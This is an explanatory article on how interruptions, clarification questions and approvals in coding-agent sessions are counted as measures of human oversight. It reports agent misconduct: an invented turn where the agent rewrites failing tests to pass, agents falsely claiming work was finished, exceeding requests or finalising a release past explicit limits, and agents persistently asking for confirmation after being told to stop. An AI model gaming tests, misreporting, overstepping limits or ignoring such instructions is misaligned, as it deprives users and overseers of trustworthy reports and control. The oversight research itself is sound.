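# Human Interruptions and Agent Questions as Measures of Oversight in AI Agent Sessions

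## How an agent session stops, and who stops it

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools to do things like run code or edit files. While it works, the person who set the goal can halt or redirect it, and the agent can pause to ask that person for information or a decision. In 2026 researchers published large counts of both events from logs of real work, and read them as evidence about human oversight, meaning whether people still watch, steer and stop the systems that act for them. Most of the logs and most of the vocabulary come from coding agents, which write and repair software.

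### What happens in a turn

A coding agent is a language model plus a program that gives the model tools and carries out its requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the user's instruction to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request for an action such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the text the model has already received, and queries the model again. One instruction can set off hundreds of these calls. The cycle ends when the model returns a message and no tool call.

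Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user who types "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant source files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again to check the edit. It then reports to the user, who may or may not have watched it work. The user reads the report and types the next instruction.

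A session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent, and consists of turns. A turn is the agent's work from one user message until the agent finishes or stops, or the user stops it. Some turns last a few seconds and others most of an hour, which is one reason to be careful with any "per turn" figure.

### Who causes a pause

A person interrupts an agent by halting or redirecting it while it is still working. In Claude Code, people usually do this by pressing Esc. The program then cancels the tool call in progress and waits for a new instruction. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* notes that the work done so far stays in place. xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts* lists Ctrl+C for the same purpose in its agent.

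The user can also type a correction and press Enter without stopping anything. If tool calls are running, Claude Code holds the message until they finish, then passes it to the model within the same turn so the next step can take it into account. This fits the definition of an interruption as well as pressing the stop key does. In the session logs that *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected from open-source developers, a hard stop appears as the text "Request interrupted by user", but a correction that stops nothing probably doesn't produce that line.

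When an agent asks a clarification question, it pauses on its own to get information or a decision from the user. In one of their early attempts, Anthropic's engineers had the model write its questions in a fixed text format, but they found that it sometimes added sentences, dropped options or abandoned the format. They then built a dedicated tool, AskUserQuestion. When the model calls it, a dialog opens on the user's screen and the agent's loop pauses until the user answers, according to Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent*. Anthropic's *User input* states that each call carries one to four questions, with two to four options each, and that the user can type a different answer under "Other". For example, a user who wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app might be asked whether to build one app for all phones or a separate one for each type.

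Questions asked through the AskUserQuestion tool are easy to count because every call leaves an entry in the log. But a model can also end its turn with a question in ordinary prose, as Bolin points out for Codex, and a search for AskUserQuestion will miss it. Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job, cannot use the tool.

An approval request looks much like a clarification question on the screen, but it comes from the product, not from a decision by the model to consult someone. When the model requests a tool call, the program checks the call against its permission rules. If no rule allows the call, the program holds it and shows it to the user, who can allow it once, allow all calls of that kind from then on, or refuse and say why. Anthropic says permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model". No instruction to the model changes what the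 rules allow.

Both the user and Claude Code play a part in stopping a session for plan review. The user switches to plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes changes but does not edit the source files. When the plan is ready, Claude Code displays it with a menu. The user can approve the plan and let the edits run, approve it and check each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. Clarification questions are especially common in this mode because the product prompts the model to gather requirements before proposing anything.

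Often nobody stops the agent, and it finishes, reports and waits. The user's next message is pushback if it corrects the work ("you changed the wrong file"), rejects it ("undo that") or reports that it failed ("this still doesn't work"), to use examples from Baumann and colleagues. A message such as "now add a login page" isn't pushback, because it only moves the work along. Pushback is harder to count than presses of the stop key, because somebody has to read each message in context and judge it. Baumann and colleagues used a language model for this.

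### Permission settings

The number of approval requests a person sees depends mostly on the permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In "Accept edits" mode, it edits files and runs a few routine file commands inside the project folder without asking, but still asks about other commands. In auto mode, a separate AI model allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Bypass permissions mode removes nearly all the prompts, though by default the program still asks before deleting certain critical folders. The user cycles through the modes with Shift+Tab, and the bottom of the screen shows the current one.

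Auto-approve is the general term for a setting that lets an agent act without a person approving each action. Other products have close equivalents, such as OpenAI's Codex, which has three common approval policies: the agent asks before running any command outside a trusted set, asks only when it needs to go beyond its sandbox (the part of the computer it can access), or never asks.

These settings also affect how often users interrupt and how often the agent asks questions. A user in Manual mode can reject a bad command at the approval prompt, but under auto-approve there is no prompt, so the user has to interrupt to object. Auto mode also nudges the model to keep working without stopping to clarify. Claude Code required manual approval by default in early 2026, whereas current versions start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, so counts from the beginning and end of the year would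 cover people working under different defaults.

### Ten turns, counted

An invented session shows how the counting works. Ines maintains a climbing gym's booking website. Her employer has turned auto mode off, so she starts in Manual mode, plans one feature in plan mode, and from then on lets file edits run without approval. She has also allowed the test command to run without approval. The last column counts actions, meaning tool calls that read, edit or run something.

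| Turn | Ines's message | What happens before the turn ends | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How does the site handle cancellations? | The agent reads the code and explains | 6 |
| 2 | Plan a waiting list for full classes | One question dialog (how many people may wait?), then plan review; Ines approves and the agent builds it | 41 |
| 3 | You put the newest names first, it should be the oldest | The agent fixes the order | 7 |
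| 4 | Email people when a place opens | Two question dialogs: at once or in a daily digest, and later, which of two mail services to use | 34 |
| 5 | Install the mail service's test kit | Approval request for the install command; Ines allows it | 8 |
| 6 | Fix the failing tests | The agent starts rewriting the tests to make them pass; Ines presses Esc | 23 |
| 7 | Leave the tests alone and fix the code | The agent fixes the code | 27 |
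| 8 | Write a script that deletes old bookings | The agent ends with a question in its message: how old is "old"? | 9 |
| 9 | Two years | Ines types "keep any with unpaid fees" while the agent works, and it adjusts | 31 |
| 10 | Summarise today's changes for a colleague | The agent writes the summary | 14 |

The interruption rate is the share of turns that contain an interruption. Two of the ten turns (6 and 9) do, so the rate is 20%. The question rate is the share of turns that contain a clarification question. Three turns (2, 4 and 8) do, so the rate is 30%. The plan review in turn 2 and the approval request in turn 5 count toward neither rate. The message that opens turn 3 is pushback against the work in turn 2. The message that opens turn 7 also corrects the agent, but it completes the interruption just before it, so counting it as pushback would record the same objection twice.

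The session has 200 actions, so the two interruptions make 1 per 100 actions and the four questions make 2 per 100. By this measure, the agent asked twice as often as Ines interrupted. By share of turns, it asked one and a half times as often, because turn 4 held two question dialogs but counts only once. In other data, the choice of unit can reverse the comparison. A share of sessions would not help here, since the one session contains both events and both rates are 100%.

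The definitions matter as much as the unit. Someone who counted only presses of the stop key and calls to AskUserQuestion would get an interruption rate of 10% and a question rate of 20% from the same ten turns. The rates also depend on where a turn ends. Baumann and colleagues count a turn as lasting until the agent gives its response, so a dialog in the middle does not end it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's agents, instead times each turn until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. If every dialog ends a turn, Ines's session has 13 turns, an interruption rate of 15% and a question rate of 31%. Each figure is correct under its own definitions, so two studies that report an "interruption rate" may have measured different things.

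### Why anyone compares the two

Interruptions and clarification questions both give the person a decision to make. To take control by interrupting, the person has to be watching, notice that something is wrong and act before the damage is done. A clarification question doesn't require the person to watch, but it does depend on the agent detecting that it lacks something it needs and handing control back. People could watch less if agents asked whenever they should. If agents seldom ask, their mistakes reach users without warning, and users may miss them.

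An agent that stops to ask hands back only some control, because stopping to ask is itself a form of agency, as Anthropic concedes in a footnote. The agent picks the moment and the subject, and in a dialog it also writes most of the options. Ines could choose between an immediate email and a daily digest because the agent offered her those two options. The agent didn't ask her which order the waiting list should run in, and she found that out by looking.

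Anthropic says that the model, the user and the product's design together determine how independent an agent is in practice, and a change in any of them can change both rates. People who build and study agents have therefore interpreted the rates in four ways.

- On the most favourable view, the counts show oversight maturing, as experienced users give up approving every step and intervene where it matters, while agents ask when they are unsure.
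- A second view is that agents ask too little, and that users make up for it with interruptions and pushback.
- Others hold that people are poorly placed to check a stream of routine actions, and that an automated reviewer should handle most of the stops.
- The most worried view is that fewer stops can hide a loss of human control, because a person who has stopped paying attention also stops interrupting.

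The views differ on three questions. The first is whether agents ask at the right moments or merely often. The second is whether a person who interrupts can still redirect the agent, given how much it may have done by then and how little of it the person may have followed. The third is whether changes in the number of interruptions and questions over time mean that the agent has improved or that the person's control has weakened.

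## The view that questions and interruptions show oversight maturing

Miles McCain and colleagues give the most favourable reading of the two rates in a study Anthropic published in February 2026. They argue that people who gain experience with an agent keep supervising it, but stop approving each step and instead let it run, stepping in when something goes wrong. They also argue that an agent that stops to ask when it is unsure catches some of the moments a person would otherwise have to notice. If they are right, a fall in approvals is not a reason to worry, and a regulator who required approvals would be protecting the wrong form of oversight.

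### What the researchers could see

Anthropic's researchers could link requests into whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's own product, and see how long each turn ran, what ended it, and how many sessions the user had run before. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models through its public API, they could see only single tool calls, which they couldn't reliably join into sessions. All their findings about interruptions and questions therefore come from Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026, and people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software work.

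Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions, so Claude read them and assigned the labels that need judgement, such as how complex the user's goal was or why someone interrupted. The team sampled 500,000 interactive sessions for the comparison by complexity, and 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns to study the reasons behind each kind of stop. Sampling error is small with samples this large (the margins on the complexity comparison are under one percentage point), so any serious error is probably in the labels or in what people infer from them.

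The researchers also measured how long turns lasted. The median stayed near 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. The researchers infer that better models were not the only cause, and suggest that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it bigger jobs. Approving every action in a 45-minute turn would mean sitting at the keyboard for most of it, so it isn't surprising that people look for another way to supervise.

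### From approving to watching

Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. This suggests that experienced users were still paying attention, although the rise in auto-approval alone would suggest that they had got used to the agent and stopped checking.

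Anthropic explains the two curves as one change of habit. New users approve or reject actions at the approval prompt, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, whereas experienced users let it run and interrupt. The researchers add that experienced users may also have better instincts about when to step in. This is a good argument, and it depends on both curves.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run uninterrupted. Half of all turns end in about 45 seconds, and many of those offer nothing to interrupt, so the figure is less worrying than it sounds. But the percentage counts a ten-second turn the same as a forty-minute one, and a watchful user matters most in long turns.

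Several things besides maturing oversight could produce the same trends, and the researchers name most of them. Manual approval was the default at the time, so a beginner's low auto-approve rate was partly Anthropic's choice. Some of the increase is just people finding the setting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that the default would change for most individual and team plans, and an October update extended the change to most Claude apps. A beginner today may therefore see few approval prompts from the first session, without having developed the trust or instinct that the February study attributes to experience.

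Harder tasks could explain part of the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may give agents harder tasks, which need more human input regardless of the user's experience, and the study found that people interrupt more on complex work.

The curves cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day, including weekends. These people may have differed from casual users from the start. If so, the difference between the two ends of the curve partly reflects different users rather than learning. The researchers expect the interruption rate to level off eventually. It may already be doing so among the heaviest users, but the estimates for them are too imprecise to tell.

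The interruption rate also leaves out some objections, because refusing an action at an approval prompt doesn't count as an interruption. If a user objects to one action in every fifty, first by refusing it at the prompt and later, under auto-approve, by pressing Esc, their interruption rate rises even though they object just as often. This fits the claim that oversight changes form but doesn't support the stronger claim that experienced users watch more closely, and the curve can't distinguish between the two claims.

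*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five roles that a user can take as an agent's autonomy rises: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The change in Claude Code is roughly a move from approver to observer, though interrupting one turn in eleven is fairly active for an observer. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can treat the level of autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability. The February curves suggest that developers make only part of that decision, because people using the same product settled on quite different levels.

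Anthropic's follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives some support to the favourable reading. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write). So users who no longer approve each command may still be deciding most of what matters to them.

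The follow-up is also evidence against treating delegation as a sign of carelessness. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, and experts delegated more. One prompt led to about 12 actions in a typical expert session and 5 in a typical novice session. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in a success that Claude could verify, compared with 4% of novices', after adjustment for the kind of work and its value. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%. Anthropic suggests that the ability to steer the agent is part of the benefit of expertise.

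Expertise here means knowledge of the subject, though, not experience with the product. An accountant who has never used Claude Code can count as an expert on the first day. The result shows that people who understand the work can delegate a lot of it and still get it done. Whether practice with the agent makes people better supervisors is a separate question, which the February curves are about.

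### The agent's questions as a second layer

The other half of the argument is that the agent shares the work of oversight. The evidence is two comparisons, which people often treat as one.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude Code also asked more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster with task complexity than interruptions did.

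The two comparisons are easy to confuse because "more than twice" seems to be true of both. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, the agent asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, a ratio of about 2.3. If the 16.4% is right, and the agent asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, then its question rate on the simplest tasks must be below 8.2%. The percentages come from a blog post summarizing Anthropic's research, written by a company that sells its own AI agents, so they deserve less weight than the direction of the result.

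Comparing how often an agent asks questions on hard and easy tasks helps show whether it can tell when it needs help. Whether it asks more often than users interrupt indicates only who stops the work more, since an agent that asked constantly, whatever the task, would stop far more often than its users interrupted it and still be unable to tell when it needed help.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions with task complexity to suggest that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". We would expect a calibrated agent to show this rise, but a much cruder agent could show it too. An agent that asked at random, with a 1% chance before each action, would ask a question in about 10% of turns with 10 actions and about 22% of turns with 25 actions.

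However, longer turns give agents more chances to ask questions and users more chances to interrupt, so they should raise both rates by a similar factor. Questions rose faster than interruptions, so length alone probably can't explain the result, which gives Anthropic's view some support.

Plan mode is an alternative explanation that is harder to dismiss, and the researchers mention it themselves. People probably use it more for hard tasks, and the product encourages extra questions in that mode. This would raise the question rate on hard tasks without changing the interruption rate, which is the pattern in the data. Those questions might still be useful to the user, but they would come from a product designer's decision that hard tasks deserve questions, and would be little evidence of whether the model can tell when it is unsure.

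The complexity labels could add to the effect. If Claude judged a session's complexity from a transcript that included the questions, the questions themselves may have made the session look more complex.

The researchers also concede that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and counting questions cannot show whether it does. Questions also do not outnumber interruptions in every setting. Baumann and colleagues found that interruptions were more common among open-source developers.

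### Why each side stops

The counts include every interruption as an act of oversight and every question as an act of deference. The reasons Claude assigned to each help show how far this is true. Anthropic's researchers merged some closely related groups of reasons and tidied their names.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
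| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

The listed reasons cover 92% of the agent's stops but only 68% of the interruptions. This may be because people who press Esc rarely say why. If their next message is a correction, the reason is fairly clear, but if they stop the agent and leave, Claude has to guess.

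Only 32% of interruptions fit the description of a supervisor who notices that the agent is missing something and supplies context or a correction. In another 5%, the user redirected the agent because the requirements had changed. The 17% for slow, hanging or excessive work include both good supervision, such as stopping an agent that is doing far more than anyone asked, and simple impatience with frozen software. In 14%, the user already had what they needed or preferred to do the next part by hand. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, so if their interruptions have the same mix of reasons, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns.

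Some of the agent's stops should also be excluded. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that Claude "limits its own autonomy" when it seeks guidance although it could have continued alone. An agent without a password could not have continued, so the 12% of stops for missing credentials don't qualify. Many of the 21% for diagnostic information probably don't either, if the agent needed the user to run something it couldn't run or report something it couldn't see. In another 59%, the agent handed over a decision. Most of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, which usually prevents wasted work more than it prevents harm. In 11% of all stops, the agent sought approval before acting, which is the closest to a safety check.

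If the overall shares of reasons for stopping are applied to Cosmic's figures for the hardest tasks, agents ask questions that hand over a decision in about 10% of turns, and people interrupt to correct or redirect the agent in under 3%. Interruptions would reach only about 6% even if every unlisted reason and every complaint about slow or excessive work counted as redirection. This estimate assumes that people and agents each stop for the same reasons on hard tasks as on tasks in general, which may not be true. Still, in Anthropic's data the agent seems to hand decisions to people more often than people step in to take them.

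### Agents outside Claude Code

The API data is broader but harder to fit to the argument, because people were less involved in harder work. Claude judged that a human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws without help.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more autonomy. The researchers couldn't check the second explanation because they couldn't tell from API traffic how long a user had been using the agent.

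They treat 87% and 67% as upper bounds on human involvement. Their manual check of Claude's labels found that Claude was nearly always right when it ruled out human involvement, but sometimes detected a human where there was none. A tool call can contain a person's words without that person steering the agent, for instance when a company uses an agent to moderate messages from the public. The true rates are therefore likely to be lower, and the gap between them could be wider or narrower than 20 points, depending on where the false detections fell. The labels can also miss human involvement, since a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, in a system that Anthropic can't see.

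The researchers call this "a similar pattern" to the one in Claude Code, but it lacks the rise in interruptions that made the decline in step-by-step approval there reassuring. Isolated tool calls don't show whether people were watching and ready to step in. The 67% rate of involvement on complex tasks could reflect mature supervision, but it could equally mean that a third of the work had no supervisor.

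Other API figures are more reassuring. Claude classified 80% of tool calls as having at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and only 0.8% of actions as irreversible. But nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, and the researchers note that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can run it, test it and compare versions before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. The researchers expect the shift from approving actions to monitoring them to be slower in those fields, or to take another form. The data also comes from a single provider, and agents built on other companies' models may ask questions more or less often than Claude does.

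### The case against approving every action

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a human to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The researchers want regulators to ask whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively, without prescribing what form their involvement takes. They advise developers to keep studying agents after release, train models to recognise their own uncertainty and raise it with the user, and give users a trustworthy view of what the agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it.

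The study's own data supports this only indirectly. It shows that many people stop approving actions when the product lets them, but the researchers didn't measure what approvals prevented, so it doesn't show that those approvals were useless. Anthropic also sells the agent, and an agent that needs fewer approvals is easier to sell.

Evidence about approval itself supports this view better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough clicking. Simon Willison, an independent developer, also argued on his blog that constant requests for approval wear people out and don't make an agent safe.

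*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) adds an experiment with people who don't work in software. Participants supervised agents on everyday tasks such as email, travel and purchases. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance that allowed a kind of action, required the agent to ask first, or prohibited it. The people who wrote rules mostly chose to have the agent ask. More actions outside the assigned task got through in their group than in either of the others, and users had approved most of these actions when the agent asked.

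But the same experiment is also evidence against dismissing approval entirely, since participants who had to approve every action let less through than those who wrote rules. Approval seems to work unevenly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that its effectiveness varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time, and that an agent is more autonomous than its settings suggest if the approvals are a formality. It proposes testing the approvers. A firm can record how long they take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It can also insert bad proposals, blocked before they do any damage, to see whether anyone notices. A regulator could ask for that evidence without requiring approval of every action.

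Anthropic's preferred standard, that people should be able to monitor and intervene, would need testing too. Anthropic accepts elsewhere that agents working with less oversight have more room to misread what users want. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found that five gave users no easy way to intervene between sending a request and getting the result. Six business platforms let companies deploy agents that start work when an email arrives or a database changes, often with no human involved while the task runs. Users of these products can't move from approving an agent's actions to monitoring its work until developers give them a way to see what it is doing and stop it.

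## The view that agents ask too little and users make up for it

Baumann and colleagues at Stanford University studied sessions much like Anthropic's and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. In their data, people interrupt the agent more often than it asks them anything, and they correct its work very frequently. The researchers suspect that agents are gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance, and that users compensate by checking and correcting their work. On this view, users object so often because the agent asks too few questions.

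People who hold this view start with how much of the work agents now do. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project, a practice programmers call vibe coding. These sessions rose from under 20% of the total in February 2026 to over half in the most recent months of the data. Yet Claude Code asked a question in about 3% of turns whether it wrote none of the final code, some of it or nearly all of it. They find this flat rate suspicious because an agent that makes more of the decisions should have more to ask about.

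It isn't proof, though, because the share of code an agent writes is only a rough measure of its autonomy. A user can dictate every detail without typing a line of code. The users Baumann and colleagues studied stayed involved when vibe coding. They put more effort into their prompts than in other sessions and pushed back about as often.

### Logs that anyone can read

The sessions come from developers who installed a logging tool from the company Entire. The tool saves a transcript of each session alongside the project's code and records which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. The Stanford team downloads these transcripts from public projects on GitHub. Version 2 of the dataset, from September 2026, holds almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories and 589 users, with more than 229,000 prompts. It covers eight widely used coding agents, but about 69% of the sessions come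 from Claude Code. The researchers used only those sessions to calculate how often users and agents each stop the work, so that they could compare their results with Anthropic's.

Outsiders can read the SWE-chat transcripts and redo any count they doubt, which they can't do with Anthropic's sessions. The drawback is that the users were early adopters of a new tool who agreed to publish their conversations with an agent, and none were working on a company's private code. About 16% of sessions come from Entire's own repository.

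The data also omits failed sessions in which the user gave up and discarded everything the agent did, because those transcripts never reach the public repository. Many of these sessions probably ended with the user pressing Esc, so the true interruption rate may be somewhat higher than the published one.

### Few questions, many objections

Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0–3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted 3.5–5.2% of turns, or 4.5% overall. They pushed back after the turn had ended in another 45.7%, for a total of 50.2%.

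The claim that users object to half of what agents do therefore depends almost entirely on pushback, which was identified by a classifier. Baumann and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, read each session up to a given prompt and label the prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these. They tested it on 100 prompts that two researchers had labelled by hand. The model chose the right label 67% of the time and was right about whether a prompt was pushback 79% of the time. The two researchers, labelling separately, had agreed on whether a prompt was pushback 94% of the time. A larger model scored 83%, but running it on every prompt would have cost far more.

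With an error rate of 21%, the true pushback rate could be anywhere from about 25%, if every error were a false alarm, to about 67%, if every error were a miss. Even 25% is eight times the rate at which the agent asked questions, so the contrast the researchers care about would still hold.

The meaning of the contrast is less clear. The classifier's instructions count a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction, and no question from the agent could have prevented that. Users changed their overall goal in under a tenth of sessions, but people also change smaller things once they see them. Work on the visible part of websites and apps, where many people only find out what they want by looking at a first attempt, had one of the highest pushback rates of any topic, at 74%.

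A separate Stanford study, reported in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), suggests that some of this back-and-forth is useful. In conversations from Anthropic's chat product, not a coding agent, friction was common but often led people to clarify what they meant and get a better result. An agent that asked more questions might move some of that effort earlier without removing it.

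Baumann and colleagues also report that agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns that began with a code-writing prompt and 2.7% of turns that began with a code-reviewing one. These figures can fit with the 3% average because the two categories make up only about 44% of prompts. "Writing" here covers creating code, restructuring it and connecting systems, while "reviewing" covers explaining code and testing it. The remaining prompts concern debugging, saving and merging changes, or fall into a large "other" category that includes messages too short to classify without context. If the agent asked questions in about 1.5–2.5% of those turns, the overall average would be 3.1%. That rate is believable because a prompt such as "commit this" leaves little to ask about. The calculation is approximate because the shares of prompts cover all the agents in the dataset, while the 3% covers only Claude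 Code.

### What a question could have prevented

A count of objections doesn't show whether a question would have helped. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing this in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, because they tried to find out what went wrong each time. They analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. The two studies are not independent, because 5,785 of the sessions came from the first release of SWE-chat. The rest came from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, and mostly involved agents built into a code editor.

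OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes of misalignment, meaning breakdowns that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected. In a second pass, it discarded nearly half of them for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of those and judged 93% genuine.

This method finds far fewer problems than the SWE-chat classifier. In command-line sessions, the kind that SWE-chat collects, Tang and colleagues found about 5 episodes per 100 turns, while the SWE-chat classifier found pushback in 46 of every 100 prompts. One episode can include several objections, and the researchers told the model to record only problems that materially held the developer up. Even so, a ninefold difference suggests that much of the pushback in SWE-chat is ordinary steering.

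In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread the developer's intent, and 44% of those misreadings traced to an underspecified request. For example, one developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent built a page that loads more memes as the user scrolls, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. A one-line question would have settled what the developer meant by pagination. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 12% of all episodes, but this figure is rough because the model's labels for causes matched the experts' labels 72% of the time.

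A broader estimate would include every misreading of intent, plus the 10% of episodes in which the agent did more than it was asked. One developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, and the agent changed the presentation's format instead of explaining. Allowing for overlap, the two groups make up about a third of episodes, so better questions might have prevented between an eighth and a third of the breakdowns that developers complained about.

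Most of the remaining episodes called for something other than a question. In the largest group, 38% of episodes, the agent broke a constraint that the developer had already stated. Similarly, a user in SWE-chat asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory notes), interrupted when the agent began running installation commands, and then repeated the request word for word. In 23% of episodes, a group that overlaps with the others, the agent misreported its own work, often by saying that something was finished when it wasn't. Fixing that takes an honest report, such as "I haven't tested this," rather than a question.

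This weakens the first half of the Stanford argument more than the second. Users do seem to be making up for the agent's failings, but often the failing is that the agent didn't follow instructions. The worst cases may be an exception. Tang and colleagues found only 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage, and in most of them the agent had crossed an explicit limit, for instance by finalising a software release without taking the few seconds needed to ask for confirmation.

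The figures on repair support the idea that users do the compensating less strongly than they seem to. Only 9.33% of episodes were visibly resolved. Of those, 91.49% needed the user's correction, about 3% were corrected by the agent itself, and in the rest the developer took over. The outcome of the other 90.67% of episodes is unknown, because people tend to report failures and move on without comment when something works. An episode also entered the dataset only if the developer had objected, so most repairs would be expected to follow an objection. If an agent fixed its own mistake before anyone complained, the method would not have recorded an episode.

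The same requirement excludes mistakes that users missed or quietly fixed by hand, so an agent that asks too little could do a lot of harm without raising the episode count. Baumann and colleagues ran an automated security scanner on the code in their dataset and found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded work, compared with 0.12 where humans wrote all the code. They link this to how rarely agents signal uncertainty, which is plausible, but the link is loose because an agent can only ask about a weakness it suspects.

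Some users complain instead that agents ask too much. Among the broken constraints, Tang and colleagues describe agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, in some cases after repeated pushback. They don't say how often this happened, so its frequency can't be compared with that of missing questions. Still, these cases show that asking more questions would not satisfy every user.

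Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes training Claude on ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. It also warns that an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of its usefulness. A rate of 3% could be the average of an agent that stays silent when it should ask and one that keeps asking people who have already answered.

### Why the two datasets disagree

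Anthropic found that Claude Code asks questions more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, though they studied the same product in some of the same months. They call the gap in question rates surprising but don't explain it.

The interruption rates are fairly close, at 3.5–5.2% in SWE-chat and 5–9% in Anthropic's data, where the rate depends on the user's experience. The question rates differ much more. The rate is about 3% in SWE-chat, while in Anthropic's data it is perhaps 8% on the simplest tasks and, according to Cosmic, 16.4% on the most complex. Whatever makes the two datasets differ must therefore mainly affect how often agents ask questions.

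Whether interruptions or questions appear more common can depend on whether they are counted by turn or by session, even when behaviour is the same. Suppose 100 sessions contain 1,000 turns. The agent asks 30 questions, each in a different session, and users interrupt 40 times, all within 15 sessions. No turn contains more than one of these events. Interruptions then occur in 4% of turns and questions in 3%, but questions occur in 30% of sessions and interruptions in only 15%.

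| | Questions | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of events | 30 | 40 |
| Share of turns | 3% | 4% |
| Share of sessions | 30% | 15% |

Interruptions are more common than agent questions per turn, but questions are twice as common per session. Real sessions vary enough in length for this difference to matter. Tang and colleagues report a median of 5 user messages in command-line sessions, but one session in twenty has 59 or more, so a few long, troubled sessions can account for a large part of any per-turn rate.

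Baumann and colleagues report their rates per turn. The caption to Anthropic's comparison gives the sample size as 500,000 sessions but doesn't state the unit of the rates. Cosmic reports Anthropic's rates as shares of turns. If that is right, both studies used the same unit and this explanation fails. Anyone can recount SWE-chat by session, and Anthropic could confirm which unit it used.

Only Anthropic's method ends a turn at each question dialog. The extra turns lower both rates by the same factor, so they don't change which rate is higher. That can change only if the agent often asks several times in one turn, because SWE-chat counts such a turn once and Anthropic's method would count every dialog.

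The published totals don't establish whether users interrupt more often than agents ask questions. SWE-chat contains 8,601 calls to AskUserQuestion, Claude Code's question tool. That is 3.8 calls per 100 prompts if all prompts went to Claude Code, and 5.5 if 69% did, in line with its share of sessions. The interruption rate of 4.5% lies between the two, so Claude Code may have opened more question dialogs than users made interruptions, even in SWE-chat. Counting both in the public logs would settle the question.

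The interruption rate is also uncertain, though less so. About 15% of interrupted turns in SWE-chat broke off just as the agent presented a plan, and Anthropic may have classed some of those as plan reviews. Excluding them all would lower the interruption rate to about 3.8%, still above the question rate.

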